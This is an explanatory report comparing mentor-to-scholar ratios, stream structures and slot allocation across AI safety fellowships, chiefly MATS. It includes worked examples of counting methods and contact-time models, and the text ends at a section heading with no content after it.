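# Mentor-to-scholar ratios and stream structures in AI safety fellowship programs

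## The five fellowships and the roles in them

An AI safety fellowship is a research program of roughly ten weeks to four months in which a newcomer to the field works on a project under an established researcher. The field includes technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend and detecting when they don't, as well as research on policy, security and biosecurity. Applicants range from undergraduates to engineers with a decade in industry, and most programs don't require previous work on AI safety. Many applicants hope to move into a full-time research job afterwards.

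MATS, SPAR, LASR Labs, ERA and the Anthropic Fellows Program are five AI safety fellowships. They differ a good deal in pay, hours and purpose, but each has to decide how many newcomers one researcher will supervise.

### Why mentor time is scarce

Mentors, the researchers who supervise the newcomers (scholars), usually also have a research job. In its retrospective on the Summer 2023 cohort, MATS wrote that mentors often had only about one or two hours a week to talk with scholars about the technical side of their research.

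How quickly a mentor uses up those hours depends on how they meet with scholars. MATS's Summer 2026 page described a stream in agent foundations, the theoretical study of when people could justifiably trust an AI system. By default, its scholars each had a weekly one-hour individual meeting, and there was also a two-hour group meeting. That comes to *n* + 2 hours of meetings for *n* scholars, or six hours for four. Arthur Conmy, whose stream in the same cohort evaluated methods for interpreting the inside of a model, scheduled a single one-hour group meeting each week. Adding scholars doesn't lengthen that meeting, but it leaves less time for each, and he fairly often added unscheduled meetings with individual scholars. Mentors in both streams also read drafts and answer messages, and most of that work grows with the number of projects.

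In a MATS survey of its Winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that time spent on one more scholar would have reduced progress on their own projects. Mentors do benefit from scholars, who also work as research assistants and give them practice at supervising. But a mentor who takes one scholar too many has to cut time from either their own research or their other scholars.

In its Summer 2023 retrospective, MATS quoted its theory of change: "We believe that our limiting constraint is mentor time." MATS would therefore rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, since a poorly matched scholar takes up hours that a better one could have had. One mentor that summer found no application good enough and accepted nobody.

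Taken literally, the claim doesn't quite fit the cohort it described, because a shortage of money capped the number of scholars that summer. MATS executives shared out scholar slots (funded places tied to a particular mentor) up to the maximum each mentor had named. The following winter, MATS again admitted fewer scholars than its mentors wanted, and it named both scholar funding and mentor time as the bottleneck. MATS reported that by Winter 2024–25, more researchers were offering to mentor than it could support. So the total supply of mentor hours probably didn't limit the size of those cohorts.

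The claim holds up better for a single mentor, because a donor can pay for another scholar but can't give the mentor more time. It also holds up better in some fields than in others. In the discussion under its Winter 2023–24 retrospective, MATS said that the availability of mentors was clearly limiting a larger move into AI governance, after two rounds of outreach had brought in few.

### The five programs

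MATS is a nonprofit that runs several cohorts a year in Berkeley and London. In reports from 2023 and 2024, its name stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The Autumn 2026 cohort lasts ten weeks, and the winter cohort lasts twelve. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a monthly stipend, housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Its main purpose is to produce researchers. In 2023, MATS said it expected more impact from what scholars went on to do than from their research during the program. It added that some mentors play down finished results and encourage scholars to change direction often, so that they get better at judging what is worth studying.

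SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is the only one of the five that is part-time and remote throughout. SPAR says it is run by Kairos, which works on building up the AI safety field. Scholars spend 5 to 20 hours a week on it, and mentors 2 to 10. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar, so someone can finish MATS as a scholar and then mentor at SPAR. Applicants apply to individual projects, each posted by a mentor. The terms in the table come from SPAR's call for its Spring 2026 round, which doesn't mention a stipend.

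LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) is a project of Arcadia Impact. Scholars work in small teams under a supervisor, and each team must submit an academic-style paper by the end of the program. In the first week, called week 0, scholars study and criticize a handful of possible projects. They then state their preferences, and LASR Labs forms the teams.

ERA, in Cambridge, admits scholars before it finds their mentors, the reverse of the usual order. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, it helps admitted scholars develop their project ideas and looks for mentors to suit, so the list of mentors changes with every cohort. ERA describes its Winter 2027 program as in-person and paid. The description doesn't give weekly hours, but ERA provides a desk in the office and meals during working hours, which suggests full-time work.

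Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, and its own researchers serve as mentors. Mentors pitch project ideas, and scholars choose among them and develop them with the mentor, aiming for a paper or other public output. Scholars work mostly with open-source models and public interfaces instead of Anthropic's internal systems, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page. The stipend in the table comes from that page; Anthropic refers applicants to its job description for the latest figure. Anthropic researchers also mentor at MATS, where they lead a stream together.

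| Program | Run by | Length | Hours and place | Pay | Who proposes the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | MATS Research, a nonprofit | 10–12 weeks | Full-time; in person in Berkeley or London, remote by exception | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Mentor, scholar or both, depending on the stream |
| SPAR | Kairos | 3 months | Part-time; remote | No stipend named | Mentor |
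| LASR Labs | Arcadia Impact | 13 weeks | Full-time; in person in London | £15,000 in total | LASR presents a handful; scholars state preferences |
| ERA | ERA | 10 weeks | In person in Cambridge, UK | £10,000 in total | Scholar, with ERA's help, after admission |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | 4 months | Full-time; shared workspaces in Berkeley and London | $3,850 a week in the US | Mentors pitch; scholars choose and shape |

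The last column matters for the ratio because a mentor who posts a project can decide in advance how many people it needs, while ERA can't know that until it has seen what its scholars want to study.

### Who does what

The programs use different terms, which makes them harder to compare. In this report, a scholar is anyone a fellowship mentors. This is the older term at MATS, which now mostly uses "fellow", as do ERA and Anthropic. SPAR uses "mentee" and LASR uses "participant". ERA uses "Research Scholars" only for people who stay on after the fellowship. A cohort is all the scholars in one run of a program.

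A mentor sets or shapes a scholar's project and meets the scholar regularly. LASR calls mentors "supervisors". MATS draws its mentors from universities, companies and independent research. A scholar may have several mentors. In the MATS stream led by Anthropic researchers, each project has a primary mentor, who makes the main decisions at its milestones, and may also have co-mentors. Some co-mentors join meetings only when needed, while others are as involved as the primary mentor, so the number of mentors in a cohort depends on which co-mentors are counted.

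A stream is one or more mentors working jointly, together with the scholars they supervise in one cohort. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page emphasizes the shared research agenda but refers to the same group of people. Streams can be loosely organized. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that hosts a MATS stream, each scholar has an official mentor, but most work on more than one project and some work with more than one mentor. A SPAR project with its mentor and scholars also fits this definition of a stream, as does a LASR team with its supervisor.

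A track is a research area that groups several streams. MATS has seven: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. ERA's site lists three "streams" (technical, governance, and technical AI governance), but these are research areas, and ERA calls them tracks in its Winter 2027 announcement. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (USC Viterbi, 2026) lists five branches of the Anthropic program, including AI safety, AI security and reinforcement learning, which are also tracks in this sense. Comparing "scholars per stream" across program websites without checking how each uses the term would therefore mean comparing a whole research area at ERA with a single supervisor's group at MATS.

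A research manager is a program employee who meets regularly with scholars about their projects and reports to the mentor, but is not their scientific supervisor. MATS and ERA both provide research management. The extension phase is a further period of funded work for some scholars after the main program. MATS offers 6 to 12 months, and ERA offers 6 months or more to those it considers its top fellows.

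### One scholar's path through a MATS cohort

Applicants for the Autumn 2026 MATS cohort first submitted a general application to as many tracks as they wanted. Applicants to the Empirical track then took tests of research taste and technical implementation, while those in Policy & Governance had a writing evaluation, according to *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (Opportunities for Youth, 2026).

Applicants who advanced then chose streams within their tracks, again with no cap. MATS compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors, which is fair because applicants address a particular research agenda and may face an interview or a work test for that stream alone. Mentors have most of the say over whom they take. MATS has described its admissions as a "chain of trust" in which advisors select mentors and mentors select scholars, with staff oversight at each stage. The final match takes both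 sides' preferences into account. According to a copy of the previous cohort's timeline on Longterm Wiki, successful applicants learned who their anticipated mentor was when they were accepted.

Applicants to the stream led by Anthropic researchers apply to all of its mentors at once, so a scholar may start without one particular mentor. The stream opens with a session in which mentors pitch projects. Scholars spend about a week trying some out and then submit preferences. From week 2, each scholar has a project, and the mentor who pitched it is their primary mentor.

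Other streams choose projects differently. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and the scholar decides how to pursue it. A stream on physical defenses against engineered pathogens offers a short list of projects. One biosecurity mentor gives the scholar wide latitude over the topic, meets them for half an hour every Monday and Thursday, and warns applicants not to expect help debugging code.

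The cohort began on September 28. Scholars can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, messages in between, and in most cases a weekly meeting with a research manager. The work is full-time, 40 hours a week, although MATS will sometimes agree to 20 for an exceptionally strong candidate with other commitments. Scholars have two fixed milestones. Around the middle of the program, after some weeks of exploration, they submit a Research Plan that sets out their question and methods. At the end, they present at a symposium, which MATS describes as a poster session that members of the AI safety community attend.

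Scholars who want to continue apply for the extension phase, which typically starts about two weeks after the main program. They can spend it in Berkeley, in London or remotely, and they still have a mentor. Under the Winter 2027 terms, the stipend rises to $7,680 a month during the extension. Because of extensions, a mentor may be supervising more scholars than a cohort list shows. The Autumn 2026 program ends on December 4 and the next one starts on January 19, so a mentor who keeps two scholars through an extension and takes three new ones in January is supervising five people.

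## Four ways to count scholars per mentor

Even within a single cohort, leaving extensions aside, "scholars per mentor" can mean several things:

- The headcount ratio is the number of scholars in a cohort divided by the number of mentors.
- Stream size is the number of scholars in one stream. A program can list the sizes or average them over its streams.
- Experienced stream size is also an average, but over scholars instead of streams, so a large stream counts for more.
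- Mentor hours per scholar is the time a scholar spends with a mentor in a typical week.

The headcount ratio is the easiest to calculate because programs often publish both totals, but it can differ greatly from the ratio most scholars in the cohort would report.

### Averaging over streams or over scholars

Suppose five mentors each run their own stream, with 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 scholars. The cohort has 15 scholars, so the headcount ratio is 15/5 = 3.0. The average stream size is also 3.0, since every stream has one mentor. But no mentor has three scholars. Four have one or two, and the other nine scholars share the fifth mentor.

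To get the experienced stream size, ask all 15 scholars how many people are in their stream, themselves included, and average the answers. Nine scholars answer 9, four answer 2, and two answer 1. The answers add up to 91, and 91/15 is about 6.1. In general, a stream of *n* scholars gives *n* answers of *n*, which add up to *n*². So, summing over streams:

experienced stream size = (sum of *n*²) / (sum of *n*)

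This is never below the plain average. If *m* is the plain average and *v* is the variance of the stream sizes (their average squared distance from *m*), then the average of *n*² is *m*² + *v*, and dividing by *m* gives *m* + *v*/*m*. Since a variance can't be negative, the result is at least *m*, and it equals *m* only when all the streams are the same size. In the invented cohort, *m* is 3 and *v* is 9.2, so the result is 3 + 9.2/3, which is again about 6.1.

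Feld and Grofman (1977) derived the same result for university classes in *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences*. At the State University of New York at Stony Brook in spring 1974, the average class had about 40 students, but the average student was in a class of 147. They pointed out that the university could have lowered the second number to the first without hiring anyone, by making its classes equal in size. In the invented cohort, five streams of three scholars would likewise cut the experienced size from 6.1 to 3.0. A fellowship would find this harder in practice, because scholars apply to particular research agendas, and someone who came to study how models work internally may not want an open place with a policy mentor.

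A mentor who accepts nobody also affects the two averages differently. Adding one such mentor to the invented cohort lowers the headcount ratio from 3.0 to 2.5. The experienced size doesn't change, because each scholar's group is the same size as before.

One big stream can dominate experienced size. For example, no scholar in the invented cohort is in a stream of six. The median can change even more sharply. The median scholar here is in the stream of nine, but if that stream had five scholars instead, the median scholar would be in a stream of two, while experienced size would fall only to about 3.2. With only a handful of streams, it's better to publish the whole list of sizes than to pick one average.

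Whether a program averages over streams or over scholars affects its measured outcomes as well as its average stream size. Feld and Grofman found that attendance averaged 62% across Stony Brook's classes, but only 52% of registered students were attending, because large classes had lower attendance rates. A fellowship that averages satisfaction by mentor could make the same mistake. If the nine scholars in the big stream were unhappy and everyone else was content, four of the five streams would be satisfied while most of the cohort was not.

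### How stream size affects contact time

Knowing a stream's size doesn't tell a scholar how much of the mentor's time to expect. A simple model helps here. Let *H* be the hours a mentor spends meeting scholars each week, and let *g* be the hours of a group meeting that everyone in the stream attends. If the mentor splits the remaining *H* − *g* hours equally among *n* scholars, each scholar gets:

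contact time = *g* + (*H* − *g*)/*n*

The table uses a mentor with six hours a week, one of them in a group meeting.

| Scholars in the stream | Individual time each | Total contact time each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 h 30 min | 3 h 30 min |
| 3 | 1 h 40 min | 2 h 40 min |
| 5 | 1 h | 2 h |
| 9 | 33 min | 1 h 33 min |

Contact time per scholar falls quickly at first and then levels off as a stream grows. Adding a third scholar reduces the time each of the first two gets by 50 minutes a week, while adding a sixth reduces it by only 10 minutes for each of the first five. I'd be wary of adding people to an already large stream on this basis, because the model leaves out reading drafts and answering messages. If the six hours also had to cover half an hour of reading per scholar, a mentor with ten scholars would have no time left for individual meetings. Six hours is also a generous assumption,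 since MATS's Summer 2023 mentors often had only one or two hours a week for technical conversations.

The headcount ratio is useful only for calculating average contact time. Suppose all five mentors in the invented cohort follow the six-hour schedule. The two scholars who have a mentor to themselves get 6 hours each, the four in pairs get 3.5, and the nine who share a mentor get about 1.6. The average is about 2.7 hours, exactly what everyone would get in five streams of three, because each mentor has the same five hours to divide. As long as every mentor has at least one scholar and the same schedule, average contact time is *g* + (*H* − *g*)/*R*, where *R* is the headcount ratio. The median scholar in this cohort gets about an hour less than the average.

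So uneven streams aren't necessarily worse on average. Feld and Grofman argued that a university could raise average participation by running many small classes alongside a few enormous ones, since small classes spend more of their time on discussion. They relied partly on a small classroom study whose result wasn't statistically significant. In a fellowship, the case for a very large stream would depend on whether its scholars get enough out of an hour and a half a week, which a cohort average can't show.

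The model's most doubtful assumption is that *H* stays fixed as the stream grows. When MATS surveyed its Winter 2023–24 mentors, only 20% said that another scholar would have reduced the time they spent mentoring the others, while the 95% mentioned earlier expected to lose time on their own projects. Many mentors would apparently have made room for one more scholar by spending more hours on mentoring.

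Two streams on MATS's *Summer 2026* page have schedules that keep each scholar's contact time the same whatever the size of the stream. The agent foundations stream combines individual and group meetings, and its *H* is *n* + 2, which gives every scholar three hours. Arthur Conmy's stream schedules only a group hour, so *H* and *g* are both 1 and every scholar gets one hour. With four scholars, an even split of that hour would leave only 15 minutes for each one's work.

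A group meeting can satisfy MATS's minimum of an hour a week at any stream size, so it makes sense to report individual and group hours separately. If everyone in the group works on the same project, the whole hour may be useful to everyone, but a scholar with a separate project may spend most of it listening to others discuss theirs.

Some mentors also hold one meeting per project instead of one per scholar, in which case *n* in the formula should be the number of projects. Six scholars working alone under the six-hour mentor would each get 1 hour 50 minutes. In three pairs, each scholar would get 2 hours 40 minutes, all of it shared with at least one other person.

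Counting mentor hours also leaves out help from anyone else. MATS expects a typical scholar at the Alignment Research Center to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. In a 40-hour week that is ten hours, compared with the one to three hours that scholars there usually spend with their official mentor.

### How co-mentors change the count

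When mentors work jointly, the headcount ratio differs from the average stream size. The same happens in schools. Boozer and Rouse (1995), in *Intraschool Variation in Class Size*, compared pupil-teacher ratios with class sizes in American schools. In a national sample, the average class had 24 students, but the average pupil-teacher ratio was 18. Part of the gap arises because some classes have two teachers, which adds a teacher to the count without adding a class. Boozer and Rouse also suspected that official figures included staff who weren't regular classroom teachers.

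The choice of measure changed Boozer and Rouse's conclusions. Pupil-teacher ratios were similar for Black and white students, but average class size was larger for Black students. They didn't claim that class size was always the better measure of a school's resources, since 30 students with two teachers may not be so different from 15 students with one.

If the stream of nine in the invented cohort had three mentors instead of one, the program would have seven mentors and a headcount ratio of 2.1. The average stream size would still be 3.0 and the experienced size would still be 6.1. The effect on contact time would depend on how the three mentors work. If they took three scholars each and kept the six-hour schedule, contact time would rise from about 1.6 hours to 2.7. If all three came to the same meetings, it would stay at about 1.6, though the scholars might get better advice.

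MATS's own reports contain both ways of counting. Its Winter 2023–24 retrospective gave the cohort as 63 scholars with 20 research mentors, but later named 23 mentors. The headcount ratio is 3.2 with 20 mentors and 2.7 with 23. MATS didn't explain the difference, but it may have counted Asa Cooper Stickland, Julian Michael, Shi Feng and David Rein as a single mentor, which would turn 23 into 20. Its call for applications (MATS, 2023) had listed the four together as researchers from one group at New York University.

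If that is the explanation, I think 23 is the better number for judging mentor time. The New York group told applicants that each mentor would probably lead a separate project with its own small team, and that each project would meet for an hour every week. Scholars chose among the projects at the start, and the whole stream also met, but for mentor time the group resembled four separate streams.

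For the next winter's cohort, MATS said it counted two mentors who were co-mentoring some scholars as one "mentor". Its report that the median scholar would have a mentor with three scholars therefore describes something close to stream size and isn't comparable to a headcount ratio. The numbers were also provisional, because some co-mentors hadn't yet divided their scholars and MATS had assigned those mentors more scholars in total than they accepted. A group counted as one large stream could have become two smaller ones once the program began.

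Counting co-mentors can instead lower the headcount ratio. MATS announced 120 scholars and 100 mentors for Summer 2026, or 1.2 scholars per mentor. If the 100 includes co-mentors who only join meetings when needed, each one lowers the ratio as much as a primary mentor who meets a scholar every week, so scholars may get less individual supervision than the ratio suggests.

### What to ask before comparing two programs

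- Whom does the program count as a mentor? The answer should cover co-mentors and mentors who ended up with no scholars. It should also come from the final list, because people drop out. Three of the 22 mentors named in the Winter 2023–24 call aren't among the 23 in the retrospective, which has four new names.
- Which scholars does it count, and at what point? Neel Nanda, who mentors interpretability research at MATS, accepted 30 people into a remote training phase that winter, and 10 of them went on to the main program. Part-time scholars need a separate line, since someone at SPAR may be working only five hours a week.
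- How many scholars are in each stream, and how many mentors share it? With both lists, anyone can work out the headcount ratio and the two averages.
- How many hours a week does a scholar spend with a mentor, alone and in a group? A median is worth having alongside the mean. Scholars in MATS's Winter 2023–24 cohort reported a median of 2.0 hours and a mean of 3.0, so a minority with a lot of mentor time probably pulled the mean up.
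- Do the figures cover extensions? About 75% of MATS scholars continue into one, and MATS estimates that extensions make up around 60% of the total time scholars spend in the program.

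## How MATS decides how many scholars each mentor gets

MATS chooses its mentors first and gives each a number of scholar slots, which the mentors fill from the applicants. In its Winter 2023–24 retrospective, MATS gave two reasons for this order. It regards mentors as the best judges of who can contribute to their projects, and cohort size depends on funding, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the mentors.

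For that winter's cohort, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, after many alumni said they would have come for less. The saving paid for about 18 more scholars in a cohort of 63. MATS also preferred to spend money on the next cohort rather than save it for a later one, because the applicants it only just rejected were generally quite talented. But its mentors still wanted more scholars than it could fund, so it had to decide whose requests to cut.

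### The 2023 rule

In both 2023 cohorts, the MATS executive team decided how many scholars each mentor got. It allocated slots based on its judgment of how valuable one more scholar would be under each mentor, without exceeding the number that mentor was willing to take. MATS wrote in its Summer 2023 retrospective that it might fill all four of an experienced mentor's slots before giving a less experienced mentor any, but that a new mentor's first scholar might be more valuable than an experienced mentor's eighth.

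The value of one more scholar is what economists call marginal value. Suppose there are six slots and three mentors, with caps of five, two and two, and the executive can score each additional scholar on a common scale. The scores here are invented:

| Mentor | 1st scholar | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 3 | – | – | – |
| C | 5 | 1 | – | – | – |

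The executive gives each slot to the mentor with the highest remaining score. The first two slots go to A (10 and 8), the next to B (7), then one to A (6), one to C (5) and the last to A (4). A ends up with four scholars and B and C with one each, for a total value of 40. Giving every mentor two scholars would look fairer but yield only 34.

The same table shows how much a cap on one mentor's scholars reduces the total value. If A would take only three scholars, the sixth slot would go to B, where it is worth 3 instead of 4, so the total would fall by only 1. Before pressing a reluctant mentor to take a fourth scholar, a program should therefore ask what another mentor could do with the slot. Funding a seventh slot would add 3, compared with an average of almost 7 for each of the first six.

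### What the rule assumes

Giving out slots one at a time always produces the highest total if each additional scholar a mentor gets is worth no more than the one before, and if one mentor's scores don't depend on which other mentors have scholars. The six highest scores in the table can then all be chosen, because each mentor's higher scores come first.

Comparing scholars one at a time can misallocate slots when a project needs two people. If a mentor D's first scholar is worth 3 and the second is worth 9, D never gets a slot, because A's fourth scholar is worth 4. But moving one slot from A and one from C to D would lose 9 and gain 12. A program with projects like D's should compare pairs or whole teams instead of single scholars.

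MATS acknowledged that the scores also depend on one another through "non-additive interactions", since what a mentor adds depends on which others MATS has already chosen. Suppose B and C study the same problem, so C's first scholar is worth only 2 once B has one. B would then get a second scholar and C would get none. If their agendas were complementary, C's score would rise instead. MATS used its judgment to account for this, aiming for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" in case some agendas failed. It was also wary of supporting too many mentors with the same research style. With about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, it thought it could unintentionally change the makeup of the field.

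The rule also requires a guess about scholars whom no mentor has yet picked. A's fourth scholar might be exceptional or barely acceptable. If MATS is right that most of its expected impact comes from the most promising applicants, the gap between two applicants could easily be larger than the gap between two mentors. Slots can also go unused, and one Summer 2023 mentor accepted nobody. Slots did not simply follow applicant demand either, since individual mentors' acceptance rates in Winter 2023–24 ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

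Scoring the scholars is the hardest part, and MATS didn't publish any scores. Its criteria for choosing mentors in Summer 2023 included how far a research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, whether it might open up a new approach, how experienced the researcher was, and what the researcher would do without MATS's support. By the next winter, it had added the opinions of trusted experts. Most of these criteria help in choosing between mentors A and B, but they are the same for A's third scholar and fourth. To judge the value of adding a fourth, the executive would need to know how well A supervises a larger group and what A would have to give up.

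### What one more scholar costs a mentor

In the survey mentioned earlier, 95% of Winter 2023–24 mentors told MATS that another scholar would take time from their own projects. A program should subtract that loss from the scholar's value. Suppose each scholar takes research time worth 3 on the same scale from A, while B and C lose nothing. A's scores become 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1. A now gets three of the six slots, B gets two and C gets one, and a fifth scholar under A would be a net loss even if a donor paid for everything. Without the adjustment, the rule gives too many scholars to the mentors whose own research is most valuable.

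Caps correct for some of this, since mentors can weigh their own research when they name one. Caps protect the other scholars in a stream less, because those scholars may lose time with their mentor but have no say in the cap. The survey also counted a mentor who would lose an hour a week the same as one who would lose a day. Both are in the 95%, so the 3 in the example can't be estimated from the survey.

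Mentors also differ in what they give up to mentor at MATS. In the same survey, 74% of respondents said mentoring took time from projects they also pursued outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of that time on projects they had no room for during the program. Some mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for another program, so their MATS slots partly replace places elsewhere, and each slot adds less than one supervised researcher to the field.

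### Advisors' ratings in Winter 2024–25

After Winter 2023–24, MATS planned an advisory board for choosing mentors. By the following winter, 87 prospective mentors had applied and together asked for about 223 scholars, while MATS expected to accept 80 scholars. The 223 is the sum of the average number of scholars each applicant said they expected to accept, about 2.6 each, so the maximum they would have taken was probably higher.

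MATS then went through these steps:

1. Prospective mentors described their field, their experience of research and mentoring, the projects they might supervise and the number of scholars they might take.
2. MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30 of them, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers.
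3. Advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas of expertise. They could also give a minimum and an ideal number of scholars for each applicant, state how confident they were, declare a conflict of interest and add notes. The median applicant had four reviewers, and all but one late applicant had at least three.
4. MATS looked mainly at the average ratings and the recommended numbers of scholars, taking confidence and conflicts into account. As a rule of thumb, it accepted everyone rated 7 or higher. It also took some applicants rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse.
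5. For each accepted mentor, MATS set the number of slots using the advisors' ratings and recommendations. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and scholars.
6. When some mentors accepted fewer scholars than MATS had offered them, it offered the spare slots to other mentors and brought in more mentors from a waiting list.

The cohort ended up with 77 scholars. Mentors had requested nearly three times as many scholars as MATS planned to take, yet MATS filled fewer of the unused slots than it had hoped. The number of places therefore can't have been the only limit by that stage. A slot that comes free late is hard to fill because a new mentor still has to find a suitable scholar.

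MATS chose both cut-offs partly to get highly rated mentors and partly to reach about 80 scholars, so the threshold of 7 isn't a minimum standard of mentor quality that other programs can copy. With funding for 160 scholars, MATS could have set the cut-offs lower. It also departed from its timetable to accept a very prominent researcher who expressed interest after it had expected to settle the numbers.

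With so few reviewers per applicant, one opinion can decide the result. Ratings of 8, 8, 7 and 4 average 6.75, just below the threshold, although three of the four advisors would have accepted the applicant. Advisors also rated different sets of people, so a harsh advisor could lower the scores of a whole research area. MATS didn't describe any correction for harshness, but it used the range from 5 to 7 partly to counter possible biases in its group of advisors. It also paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas. That makes sense, but only one of the 12 advisors specialized in agent foundations.

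A mentor's ideal number of scholars doesn't show the marginal value of each one. Suppose the advisors recommend five scholars for A, two for B and two for C, but there are only six slots. Cutting each recommendation by a third gives A 3.3 scholars and B and C 1.3 each. Rounding down leaves one slot, and the program still has to judge whether a fourth scholar under A would do better than a second under B or C. Minimum numbers help with a mentor like D, for whom one scholar is of little use but two are very useful.

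MATS didn't publish a formula for combining these inputs, so the last step was still a judgment, as in 2023. The new procedure based that judgment on better evidence, especially from scholars and research managers who had seen a returning mentor at work. It also tends to give better-rated mentors more scholars, which complicates comparisons between large and small streams.

### Where the places went

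MATS published the number of applicants, accepted mentors and scholars in each track. The "agency" track covered how ideal agents behave, interact and come to share goals.

| Track | Prospective mentors | Accepted mentors | Share accepted | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
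| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate, but its accepted mentors got the most scholars each, about 2.6 on average compared with 1.3 in governance. As a result, interpretability had 18% of the mentors but 23% of the scholars.

The low acceptance rate fits MATS's plan for a less lopsided cohort, announced after the previous winter, when 52% of scholars' presentations were about interpretability. But the advisors may simply have rated those applicants lower. Half of the advisors worked on interpretability, so the applicants had reviewers who understood the field. Without average ratings by track, it's impossible to tell how much of the low rate was due to quality and how much to deliberate balancing. The small number of scholars per governance mentor is equally hard to explain, since those mentors may have asked for fewer.

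### Whether outsiders can check the selection

MATS published its procedure so that funders and collaborators could trust it without seeing what advisors had written about applicants. It described the advisors only in aggregate, by field and type of employer. One reader commented on the MATS post that these statistics were close to useless for establishing trust, because you learn very little about an advisor's judgment from knowing that they have worked at a leading AI company or are interested in AI control. The reader wanted more specific information or, ideally, names, so that there would be someone to hold accountable.

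MATS replied that it had promised its advisors anonymity, which it thought would make their ratings more honest. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, where the integrity of the process depends on the editors, in this case the MATS team and its main funders. The reader agreed there was a tradeoff but suggested letting advisors choose to be public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that also supported MATS, had done this, and having even a minority of names had helped. The reader also doubted that anonymous peer review was a good model, since most peer review in the history of science hadn't been anonymous.

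MATS later named ten of the 12 advisors, including Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda; the other two had asked not to be named. People who know the field can now judge most of the panel, but they still can't check whether the slots followed the ratings. MATS could let them check by publishing each mentor's average rating and the number of slots offered, leaving out names and fields to keep the mentors anonymous.

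Some of the named advisors had also been MATS mentors. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any rating an advisor gave to their own application. But because the number of places is fixed, an advisor who is also applying could still gain slots by rating a rival poorly. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, but averaging over three or four reviewers would offer only modest protection against it.

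### Changes for the 2025 and 2026 cohorts

MATS expected to use almost the same procedure for Summer 2025. The ten named advisors stayed on, and MATS named five new ones, including Ben Garfinkel and Caspar Oesterheld. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, 115 prospective mentors applied, about a third more than the previous winter, and the cohort had 57 mentors and 98 scholars.

The extra applications didn't obviously make it harder to become a mentor. If all 57 mentors came through the application process, MATS accepted about half of its applicants, compared with 38 of 87 (44%) the winter before. The number of mentors rose by half, while the number of scholars rose by just over a quarter. MATS seems to have used its growth mainly to support more mentors rather than to give each one more scholars, although a change in how it counted co-mentors could explain some of this.

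By Summer 2026, part of the allocation happened after scholars had arrived. The stream led by Anthropic researchers, which MATS then called the "megastream", also had mentors from Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations. Scholars in this stream choose among pitched projects after the program starts. MATS can therefore decide how many scholars the stream takes, but the number each mentor gets depends on which projects go ahead and who joins them.

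Unlike the 2023 rule, waiting doesn't require anyone to guess who A's fourth scholar will be, because the scholars have already arrived and spent about a week trying out projects. But a popular pitch isn't necessarily the best use of another scholar. A well-known researcher could attract six people while a better project gets none, so someone in the group still needs to apply caps and compare how valuable one more scholar would be on each project.

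MATS has also moved more of the screening away from mentors. In Winter 2023–24, it could afford coding tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, and mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS evaluates applicants centrally before mentors review and rank them. This saves mentors time before the program starts, but not during it, when an extra scholar takes the most of their time.

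The rankings determine who gets a place with a mentor. MATS's account of the Winter 2027 process doesn't cover how the number of places per mentor is set, so the thresholds of 7 and 5 may no longer apply. Mentors do have more choice about when to take scholars, because MATS has opened mentor applications for Winter and Summer 2027 together. A researcher who can manage four scholars a year could ask for two in each cohort instead of four at once. That would spread out the weekly meetings, unless winter scholars who get extensions also take up the mentor's time in the summer.

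## How MATS streams are built and how their size changed

MATS decides how many scholars a mentor can take, and mentors mostly decide how to work with them. Four scholars might all depend on one researcher, or they might join a company's research team where dozens of people could supervise them. These arrangements use mentor time differently and have different problems.

### One mentor with one or two scholars

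For Autumn 2026, MATS listed a biosecurity mentor who planned to take one scholar. The mentor offers strategic advice based on a background in epidemiology and US research policy, and the scholar does the technical work independently. The scholar can try several projects in the first week but must choose one that the mentor considers useful and feasible.

In a stream this small, the scholar doesn't have to fit a project around anyone else's. The small size also suits a mentor who has little time or hasn't supervised before, because two half-hour meetings take only an hour a week and a bad match affects only one scholar.

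The main weakness of a stream of one is that the scholar depends on one person. After Winter 2023–24, one scholar told MATS that their mentor knew the project only at a high level. The scholar enjoyed the freedom and got enough mentorship, but would have liked the mentor to be more involved. MATS didn't give the size of that stream, but in a stream of one, no other scholar would know the work well enough to make up for a distant mentor.

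Some mentors bring in a colleague to help supervise. Another Autumn 2026 stream models how much measures such as early detection would reduce the harm from a pandemic. The mentor meets the scholar for 30 to 60 minutes a week, and a postdoc or PhD student from the mentor's research group also gives feedback about once a week. That could roughly double the scholar's contact time with little extra work for the mentor, but a headcount ratio probably wouldn't reflect it.

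Taking a second scholar can also help, especially if both scholars work on the same project, because the mentor can then meet them together. Streams of two are common; 15 mentors had two scholars each in Winter 2024–25, according to MATS's provisional figures.

### One mentor with many scholars

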